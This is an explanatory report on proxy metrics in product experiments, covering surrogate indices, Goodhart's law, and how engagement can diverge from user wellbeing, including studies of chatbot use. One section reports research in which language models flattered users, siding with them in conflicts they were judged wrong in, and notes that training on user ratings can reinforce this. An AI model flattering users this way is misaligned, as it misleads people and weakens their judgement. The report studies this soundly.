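Provenzano found that subtracting the shared error can make the choice of proxy worse. In his example, candidate A is the better proxy, with a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star against 0.8 for candidate B. A's shared error is also larger, at 1.0 against 0.4, because A is more closely related to the north star among individual customers. The team therefore measures 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B before correction, and 1.0 and 0.8 after a perfect correction. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk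 from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments is unchanged. The team would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

His archive of 262 experiments had this pattern, and its north star metric was very noisy, with only about 10% of the variation in measured effects being real. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When he removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, behind most of the corrections, because much of its success had come from the relationship between metrics among individual customers. In held-out real experiments, the methods ranked in nearly the order the simulation had predicted, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

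Both findings can be true, because estimating the strength of a relationship is a different task from ranking candidates. Subtraction helps more when the two kinds of covariance disagree, as with clickbait, or when the archive is large. The maths company could find out which situation it is in by splitting its past experiments. It should also make its final choice on one half and score that choice on the other. When Provenzano chose and scored on the same customers, the apparent reward of the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

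### Combining proxies in a surrogate index

A single proxy may capture only part of how a change works. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several proxies to predict the long-term outcome. The method needs older records that contain both the proxies and the outcome, and data from a new experiment that contain only the proxies. A model trained on the older records predicts the outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

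With a simple linear model, you forecast the slow result by multiplying the change in each quick metric by its weight and adding the products. Suppose that in last year's records, each extra practice day per week goes with a 4-point higher chance of being active after six months, and each 10-point rise in unaided correct answers goes with another 3 points. If a new tutor adds half a practice day per week and 10 points of unaided correct answers, the forecast is a rise of 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 percentage points in the chance of being active after six months.

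The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that only chance, or differences the team has measured and adjusted for, determines who gets the new version. Random assignment ensures this. The second is surrogacy, which means that once the team knows a pupil's proxies and background, knowing which version she used doesn't help predict her outcome. The third is comparability, which means that the proxies predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

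Surrogacy can fail in two ways. The new version may affect the outcome in a way the proxies don't capture, or something unmeasured may influence both the proxies and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different method for the second problem. The data can't reveal either failure, because the experiment didn't record the outcome and the older records predate the new version. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data alone are consistent with an effect of any size.

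Adding proxies makes surrogacy more plausible. A clickbait advert raises clicks without raising interest, but it is less likely to raise the time people then spend on the seller's site. Similarly, it is harder to "teach to" several different maths tests than to one.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, 5,445 people took part in a randomised trial, and records covered nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this figure using only Riverside's early results and an index built from records of 13,725 people in three other places.

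| Quarters of data | Effect seen so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year effect, while the effect observed up to then was almost double the nine-year effect because the programme's early gains later faded. After one quarter, the index was badly wrong, and its standard error of 0.3 points didn't reflect this because standard errors measure only the uncertainty from limited data, not the possibility that the assumptions are false. The trial was also a favourable case for the index, since the other three places had run versions of the same programme, and a company with an entirely new feature has no such records.

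### When the proxy has the wrong sign

In the surrogate paradox, a change improves a proxy that correlates with better long-term results, but makes those results worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how unmeasured causes can raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention in the same experiment.

Evening reminders could produce the paradox in the maths app. If they add half a practice day per week, the index forecasts a gain of 2 points in six-month activity. But perhaps practice days were correlated with staying only because pupils who like maths do both, and pressing pupils to practise doesn't make any of them stay. If the reminders also annoy enough pupils to lower activity by 3 points, the true effect is −3, and the forecast has the wrong sign even though every number used in it was correct.

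A bigger experiment would not help here. It would measure the extra half day more precisely and make the team more confident in the forecast of 2 points.

### How often short and long effects agree

Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that such reversals are rare. Microsoft, for example, once looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. The participants thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. The exceptions they named were changes to how a platform weighs the quality of content (discussed in the next section), aggressive charging in games, and some experiments with prices.

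The size of an effect is much less stable than its sign. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily active users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Other effects grow over time. A new content ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test picks up only about 15% of it. Teams can multiply short-run effects by a conversion factor, but estimating that factor requires long experiments of a similar kind.

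The agreement on signs comes from people with unusual access to unpublished results, rather than from a count of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and they run long experiments mostly for important changes, so the experiments that could have shown a reversal are not a random sample.

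The best public count of how often a quick metric leads to the same decision as a slow one comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction would have led to the same launch decision as the actual 63-day average about 95% of the time.

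The 95% agreement makes the index look better than it is, because most versions had no clear effect. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% were clear successes at 63 days, and it would have launched 65% of all the clear successes. Together with the 95%, these rates imply that only about one version in ten was a clear success, so launching nothing would have matched the 63-day result about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, the index would launch about 62 of the 96 successes and about 16 other versions. None of those others was significantly harmful at 63 days.

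Two-week tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the successes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests, but could run up to four times as many in the same period. The calculation assumes that extra tests take few resources and that the company has enough equally good ideas for them. It also treats two months as the long term, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average they are used to predict.

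The Netflix index used only earlier readings of its own target. Workshop participants agreed that such autosurrogates are often hard to beat, but they mostly meant that autosurrogates lead to the same decisions as the long-term result, which is easier to achieve than an accurate forecast. Autosurrogates do worse for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and where a company can raise revenue now at the cost of revenue later. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case of the last kind. After the first month, a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue, but choosing whom to target based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice.

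Many participants distrusted indices built from ordinary user records rather than experiments. Someone with plenty of free time may use a platform heavily this week and still use it next year, and no list of measured characteristics fully accounts for that. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, researchers tried a range of methods for estimating long-term effects without using the random assignment. Many gave biased estimates, and some got the sign of the effect wrong. A permanent change to a product raises another problem because it keeps affecting people after the test, in ways the early proxies can't have recorded.

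Two organisations at the workshop used such indices and found that effects on them correlated highly with long-term effects in A/B tests. An index can give biased estimates of the size of an effect and still be useful for choosing between versions. Participants still preferred simple indices, because product managers want to know why a number moved and stop trusting an index that nobody can explain.

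### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a company can measure the north star during the test, but too imprecisely to rely on it. A subscription service knows who cancelled by the end of an experiment, yet few changes affect cancellations enough to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two measured effects. The best weights are approximately proportional to

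(Σ + (1 + *z*²) × 2Ω ÷ *n*)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is a table of the variances and covariance of the true effects across past experiments. Ω is the same kind of table for individual users' metrics, and *n* is the number of users in each group. Γ lists how strongly the true effects on each metric vary with those on the north star. The company launches only if the blend is at least *z* standard errors above zero, and 1.645 is a common choice for *z*. After the calculation, the team rescales the weights to add up to 1.

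In Chou's simulation, the true effects have a variance of 1 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star, with a covariance of 0.08, which is a correlation of 0.8. The users' metrics have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8. With these values, the formula reduces to

proxy's weight = 2,471 ÷ (*n* + 1,668)

for groups of more than about 800 users.

| Users per group | Proxy's weight | North star's weight |
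|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the number of users in the test grows, the north star metric becomes precise enough to use directly, and the proxy is no longer needed. The weights can't be compared directly because the two metrics are on different scales. A typical true effect is 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the north star, so with 10,000 users the proxy contributes about 0.21 to the blend and the north star about 0.08. The north star contributes more than the proxy only in larger tests.

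If a team keeps relying on the proxy alone, larger tests make it more likely to launch changes that have no effect on the north star. With Chou's values, the company would launch about 34% of these changes with 2,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000, while a valid test of the north star would lead it to launch 5%. These changes do move the proxy, up or down, and a larger test detects smaller movements, so the rate approaches 50% as tests grow.

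Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. Clicks showed a significant effect in about 60% of the versions tested, and plays in about 25%. At the median size of five million users per group, the best blend weighted clicks at 52% and plays at 48%. Below about two million users, it used only clicks. He estimated that the blend would have produced at least as many plays as either metric alone at every test size in the data, and more when it included both.

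### Goodhart's law

The methods so far use a proxy to measure changes that people made for other reasons. Once a team starts making changes to raise the proxy, the proxy tends to become less closely related to the slow result. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Part of the effect is statistical and arises without bad intentions. Suppose a version's score is its true value plus noise, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 20 versions scores, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.6. Half the variance in the scores comes from true value, so the winner's true value is, on average, about half its score, or 1.3.

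Choosing by the score still helped, since the chosen version is worth about 1.3, compared with 0 for a version picked at random and about 1.9 for the best of the 20. But the team will report twice the improvement it made. If it tries 1,000 versions, the winner scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3, so the exaggeration grows from 1.3 to 2.3. With a worse proxy, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, the winner among 20 versions scores 4.2 and is worth only 0.8.

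Testing the winning version again on new users corrects for luck in sampling, but not for a lasting difference between the quick metric and the slow result it stands in for. A version that scores well because its bright buttons attract accidental taps will score well the second time too.

Metric gaming does more damage because it raises the score in ways that were rare or absent in the past. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. In the maths app, past experiments might show that each extra percentage point of pupils active on day 7 led to half a point more on day 60. A reminder on the morning of day 7 could raise that day's activity by 10 percentage points, for a forecast gain of 5 points on day 60, but leave actual day-60 activity unchanged. The link held in the past because teams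 had raised day-7 activity by improving the app.

A team can game a quick metric without intending to. If product managers earn bonuses for day-7 activity and test many kinds of reminder, the one best timed to raise activity on day 7 will win, whether or not it improves the slow result. The team can make gaming harder by measuring activity on several unannounced days, and by checking whether each winning change works in the way the team wrote down when it chose the metric.

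### Checking the proxy again

A proxy that worked for one kind of change may fail for another. Workshop participants generally agreed that surrogate indices perform well only among experiments of the same class, so an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a new ranking algorithm. Even within a class, an index goes out of date as the changes evolve. The maths company should therefore recheck its proxy at fixed intervals and when it moves from adjusting hints to redesigning the tutor.

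The check requires some experiments long enough to observe the north star. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few can test an existing index. Building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and often many more, because each measured effect is imprecise. At least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or longer. Drawbacks include withholding a better version from some users and keeping old code working.

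Long experiments can also mislead. A test that enrols whoever opens the app during a given week includes too many heavy users and nobody who was away. In some experiments, engineers keep improving the new version during the test, so the final result reflects a series of changes rather than the one the company first tested. The average can also hide groups for whom the proxy fails. In the maths app, for example, more practice might be linked to staying among confident pupils but to giving up among anxious ones. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for auditing an existing proxy by scoring its reliability and searching for such groups.

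Once a year, the maths company could keep a random tenth of pupils on the old tutor for six months. It could then compare the actual difference in activity with the difference it had forecast from its proxy in the second week.

### What the proxy is a proxy for

Every test in this procedure compares the proxy with the north star, and companies choose north stars that matter to the business. Provenzano used profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it, and Chou used plays. The workshop participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business outcomes. A proxy's alignment with such a north star is evidence about wellbeing only if the north star is itself evidence about wellbeing.

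Suppose a version of the tutor keeps pupils up late, and raises both practice days in the first week and activity after six months. The number of practice days was a sensitive proxy, it moved in the same direction as long-term activity, and a long experiment confirmed the forecast. None of these checks would detect the lost sleep, and running the experiment for another year would only improve the estimate of retention.

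The statistical methods would work just as well with a different target. Athey and colleagues used theirs to forecast employment and earnings, which matter to the people in the programme. The maths company could replace its north star with its termly questionnaire on confidence, sleep and free time, and look for quick measures that predict the answers. It could also use such a measure as a guardrail, a limit that no launch may cross. In either case, it would first need experiments in which pupils had answered the questionnaire.

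## Where engagement and users' interests part

Companies that treat retention as a sign that users benefit rely on revealed preference, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. If this is true of a product, engagement is an easy and useful way to measure its value to users. If it isn't, a company that consistently acts on its experiment results may make the product worse for its users.

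### The best case for engagement

Users know things about their own lives that a company can't see. A pupil who asks an AI tutor for help finds out whether the hint made sense, and next time she can ask it again or ask her brother. After coming back 50 times, she has tried the product more thoroughly than any research team.

Spending half an hour with the tutor also means giving up other uses of that time, whereas ticking "very useful" in a survey takes a second. Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with 18 experts from platforms and universities. Several participants had found that asking whether a post makes "you" angry gives different results from asking whether it would make "people" angry.

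Outsiders can badly misjudge what is good for someone else. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. An observer might have called some of them dependent, but a company that made them chat less for their own good might have taken away the only help they had.

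Experiments with social media feeds support the case for engagement. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, reply or keep watching. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that these feeds consistently retain more users than chronological feeds, which put the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking includes quality filters.

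Some choices reveal very little about what users prefer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. A company that treated both figures as measures of preference would reach conflicting conclusions about how many people want likes hidden.

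### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

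The model divides a user's decisions between impulse, which responds to whatever is on the screen, and considered preference, which determines whether she opens the app at all. Suppose the maths app adds short puzzles that load one after another. While a pupil is still benefiting, each puzzle is worth *v* to her. It also takes up time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere. After each puzzle, there is a chance *q* that she would benefit from another one. There is also a chance *p* that the puzzle draws her straight into the next one before she has considered stopping. On average,

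value to her = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *p* × *W* ÷ (1 − *p*)

puzzles per session = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

She benefits from the first 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) puzzles. She plays the remaining *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) after she has had enough, and each reduces the total value to her by *W*. If she expects that total to be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

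| Chance that impulse carries her on (*p*) | Puzzles per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

As the puzzles become harder to put down, sessions grow from five puzzles to seven while their value to her falls by 80%, and then she quits. A team that watched only session length would see steady growth until it suddenly lost one of its most active users. The longest session she would accept is 7.5 puzzles, at which point its value to her is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when *p* is the only thing a platform changes, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

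Better puzzles can raise engagement by the same amount. If the company improves them so that *q* rises from 0.8 to 5/6, while *p* stays at zero, a session grows from five puzzles to six and its value rises from 2.5 to 3. Raising *p* to 1/2 also gives six puzzles, but the value falls to 1.5. An A/B test that measures session length can't distinguish these two changes.

Many changes make a product both harder to put down and more worthwhile. Suppose livelier puzzles do this, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.8 × *p*. The value of a session then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as it grows from five puzzles to six, but falls back to 2.5 by eight puzzles and to zero at about eleven. A team might therefore check engagement against benefit and find that they rise together, but a year later, after the team has pushed the same kind of change further, that finding might no longer be true.

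The model shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also assumes that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth to them. If they do, a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because nobody would go back to an app that left them worse off than staying away. But a return visit doesn't show how much the user benefits, since the pupil in the table returns just as reliably for a value of 0.5 as for 2.5. Users may also return because the alternative is poor. One person in the study by Vecchione and colleagues couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate, and a chatbot doesn't have to be very good to be worth returning to when so little else is available.

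In principle, users could teach an algorithm what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers how much effort this takes, using the example of a music service that plays one song after another. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works, but on impulse listens to ten lively songs in a row and only four calm ones. Even if she accepts every calm suggestion, she has to refuse more than 60% of the lively ones before calm music brings the service more listening time than lively music does, and most people are unlikely to keep that up.

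### Paying people to leave social media

Economists have tested whether people's use of social media matches their interests by paying them to stop. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked US Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose who would deactivate from among those willing to accept roughly that amount or less.

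Leaving Facebook freed up about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Weeks after the experiment ended, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. People felt slightly better after giving up something they valued at $100, which suggests that their choices didn't perfectly reflect their wellbeing. They weren't necessarily wrong to value it that highly, since people may value keeping up with the news even when it doesn't cheer them up.

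In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied self-control problems among about 2,000 smartphone users. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, without paying them to use it. The group's use of social media and web browsers fell by about 16%, which suggests that some people had been using these apps more than they wanted. Another group was paid to cut down for three weeks and continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. The researchers estimated from a model of their data that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, people would choose most of their use even on reflection, but a company can't tell from its logs which minutes result from self-control problems.

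People may also use a product because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with US college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). If other students stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. A student who leaves alone misses what her friends share, so it makes sense for each student to stay while the others do, even though many would prefer that the platform didn't exist. The result may not apply to a product that people use alone.

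### What users thought of Twitter's choices

A ranking algorithm can greatly increase how much people use a platform while showing them only slightly more of what they say they want to see. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how much users preferred the tweets the algorithm chose.

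The study recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because everyone rated tweets from both feeds, differences in taste between people can't explain the results.

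Readers preferred the ranked tweets overall, but by a barely noticeable 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also a little happier (0.12).

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets according to the participants' own answers. These feeds were less angry and made people happier. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and they were about as hostile towards those opponents as before. Asking people what they want corrects some faults of ranking by engagement, but people can also ask for things that make them less informed or less fair.

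Rating 20 tweets one by one is different from scrolling, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because the study covered a single point in time, it couldn't show whether the small differences add up over years, or whether writers had already learned to post the angry tweets that the algorithm favoured.

### When less use now leads to more later

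Changes to content quality are among the rare cases in which short-run and long-run effects are opposite. The table lists examples collected by Cunningham et al. and Sigerson et al.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
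| Facebook removed quality filters for some users, including those against clickbait | Posts viewed up by about 0.4% after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only its most relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Microsoft's Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Users returned less often |

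In the Bing experiment, people typed more queries because they couldn't find what they were looking for, and a team counting queries might have mistaken this for success. Over time, users lost confidence in the search engine. Clickbait probably works in a similar way, since a disappointing article still gets a click, but each disappointment makes readers less inclined to return.

Notifications can bring people back today and annoy them into leaving later. The Facebook team ran its test for a year because it had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more, according to the team's explanation reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Most companies would have ended the test while the result was still negative. Instagram has since made similar changes. Meta (2022) reported that it had substantially cut notifications, with no decline in engagement, by sending them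 to people whose behaviour they were most likely to change. A later system sent fewer notifications and raised engagement rates, according to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025). A rate can rise simply because there are fewer notifications to divide by, so total visits would be a better measure.

Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents or companies' own accounts, and the published summaries often omit the size of the long-run effect. The four experiments show that a company can harm its retention by maximizing short-term engagement. But they compared early use with later use, so they don't show whether anyone was better off.

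### Changes in use without changes in wellbeing

When platforms measure how their changes affect users' general wellbeing, they usually find no effect. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. It then surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had kept the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

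An independent experiment had a similar result. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each participant to their normal feed or to one of five alternatives, one of which replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

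Across the five alternatives, dislike of the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, although participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on computers, so participants saw the usual feeds when they used their phones.

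These null results are consistent with feeds having only modest effects. Leaving Facebook for a month improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, so reordering its posts should do much less. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The experiments make large average effects unlikely, but they could easily miss small ones, or serious harm to a few people. They also count against the claim that every gain in engagement harms users, because use went up on one platform and down on two others without any detectable change in how people felt.

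### Time spent with chatbots

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger experiments on chatbots and wellbeing, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers didn't randomise how long people chatted, and every group used a chatbot.

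Because participants were randomly assigned, the study can show that the chatbot's design affected how much people used it. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than those with text. Yet the engaging voice was not associated with worse outcomes. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those with text. This comparison is weaker than a purely randomised one because the voice influenced how long people chatted. The advantages of the voices shrank or disappeared with longer daily use.

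In the finding most relevant to engagement, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but not for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonely and chatted more as a result. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the change could have been seasonal.

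In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed ordinary and very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 responses, all from people who chose to answer. The two groups answered similarly, although heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The researchers also used software to check the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users for signs of emotional content. It rarely detected these signs for most users, but for a few, it detected some of them in more than half their conversations. An average over all users would hide these few people, and so would total engagement.

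A much larger study of a different chatbot found that people who used it more also improved more. Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, examined Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. About half the users (52.2%) dropped out early, and 1.6% were "power users". Among users who completed questionnaires at the start and after three weeks, depression fell by 0.51 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.57.

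Only 298 people, about 0.3% of users, completed the depression questionnaire both times. To cover more people, Wolfe and colleagues used a model to predict depression scores for 23,813 users. The predicted scores improved by 0.54 standard deviations for power users and by 0.13 for early dropouts. There was no control group, and people often seek help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Those who felt better may also have been more willing to continue. The researchers caution against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different outcomes were related to different patterns of use.

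The two chatbot studies are compatible, since they involved different products and measured different outcomes. In both, people chose how much to chat. To find out what the extra time does, a company would have to randomise it, for example by offering some users a daily limit, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did with phones.

### Preferring the answer that flatters

Users' ratings are a common alternative to time spent, but people can prefer answers that serve them badly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these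 posters was in the wrong. On average, the models said the user wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, assigned at random.

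In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. The effects on people who read about an imaginary conflict were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

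A team that compared the two chatbots by ratings, trust and willingness to return would have chosen the sycophantic one on every measure. Training models on such ratings can reinforce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. The evidence of harm is limited because Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised or lost a friend. No one could check who had been right in the participants' own conflicts either, and some may have had nothing to apologise for.

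### Signs that engagement is misleading

Engagement is a reasonable stand-in for benefit when people can quickly tell whether a product helped and can easily switch to another. A bus timetable app meets both conditions. The maths tutor doesn't, because a pupil may not discover until the June test that the hints taught her nothing, and her school chose the app for her. A team should be suspicious of its engagement figures if it notices any of the following:

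- Users need more activity to finish the same task. If pupils take twelve turns to solve a problem that used to take six, the number of turns has doubled because the tutor got worse.
- Much of the growth comes from items that load by themselves. The company could ask a random half of pupils to choose the number of puzzles before they start. If these pupils play fewer puzzles but return as often and learn as much, the extra ones were probably of little use to them.
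- Use depends on reminders. A test with fewer notifications should run for months, since Facebook's result was negative at first. If use never recovers, people may not have had much reason of their own to come back.
- People try to restrain themselves. They may set time limits, delete the app and reinstall it, or stop abruptly after a period of heavy use.
- Ratings go up while results outside the product get worse. Pupils may love a tutor that gives away answers, so the company should compare their ratings with how they do on the next question without help.
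- A small group accounts for most of the increase. The team should look separately at the heaviest tenth of users, and ask some of them about their sleep and their friends.
- People feel they can't leave. If the app has a class leaderboard, the company could ask pupils whether they would stop using it alone, and whether they would like the whole class to stop. A pupil who answers no and then yes is practising to keep up with her classmates.

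The company can also test the value of extra time directly. For one term, with parents' consent, it could limit randomly chosen classes to 20 minutes per evening and compare their maths scores and sleep with those of other classes. If the pupils with the limit learn just as much and sleep better, the extra time in the app is bad for them, and the company should stop counting it as a success.

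## Measuring wellbeing in a product

To learn whether a limit on evening practice helps pupils, the maths company has to measure their wellbeing as well as their maths knowledge. Wellbeing has several parts that can change in opposite directions, so the choice of measure affects which changes to the app look harmful.

### Mood, life satisfaction and functioning

Mood is how someone feels now or has felt lately. A product can change it within minutes, but so can things unrelated to the product, such as the weather. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, which researchers often record as a number from 0 to 10. It depends heavily on family, health and money, so one app will rarely change it. Functioning is how well a person can do what she needs or wants to do, such as sleeping, learning, seeing friends or putting the phone down when she meant to.

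If the tutor gives a frustrated pupil the answer to a problem she is stuck on, her mood improves, but she gets less practice at doing fractions on her own. The change looks good if the company measures mood and harmful if it measures functioning. A tutor that lets her struggle for ten minutes could have the opposite effects. A class leaderboard might keep her practising with friends until eleven at night, which she enjoys, but she would lose an hour's sleep.

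The same conflict arises for adults. In Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues' experiment, leaving Facebook improved people's mood but left them knowing less about what was going on in the world, so the result is mixed if wellbeing includes being informed.

Some definitions of wellbeing are much broader. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces a test that scores language models on seven dimensions, including character, close relationships, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. A reply can lose marks on this test for leaving out religion, which would not affect its score on a test of mood.

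Companies have three main kinds of instrument for measuring wellbeing.

| Instrument | Strength | Where it fails | Main cost |
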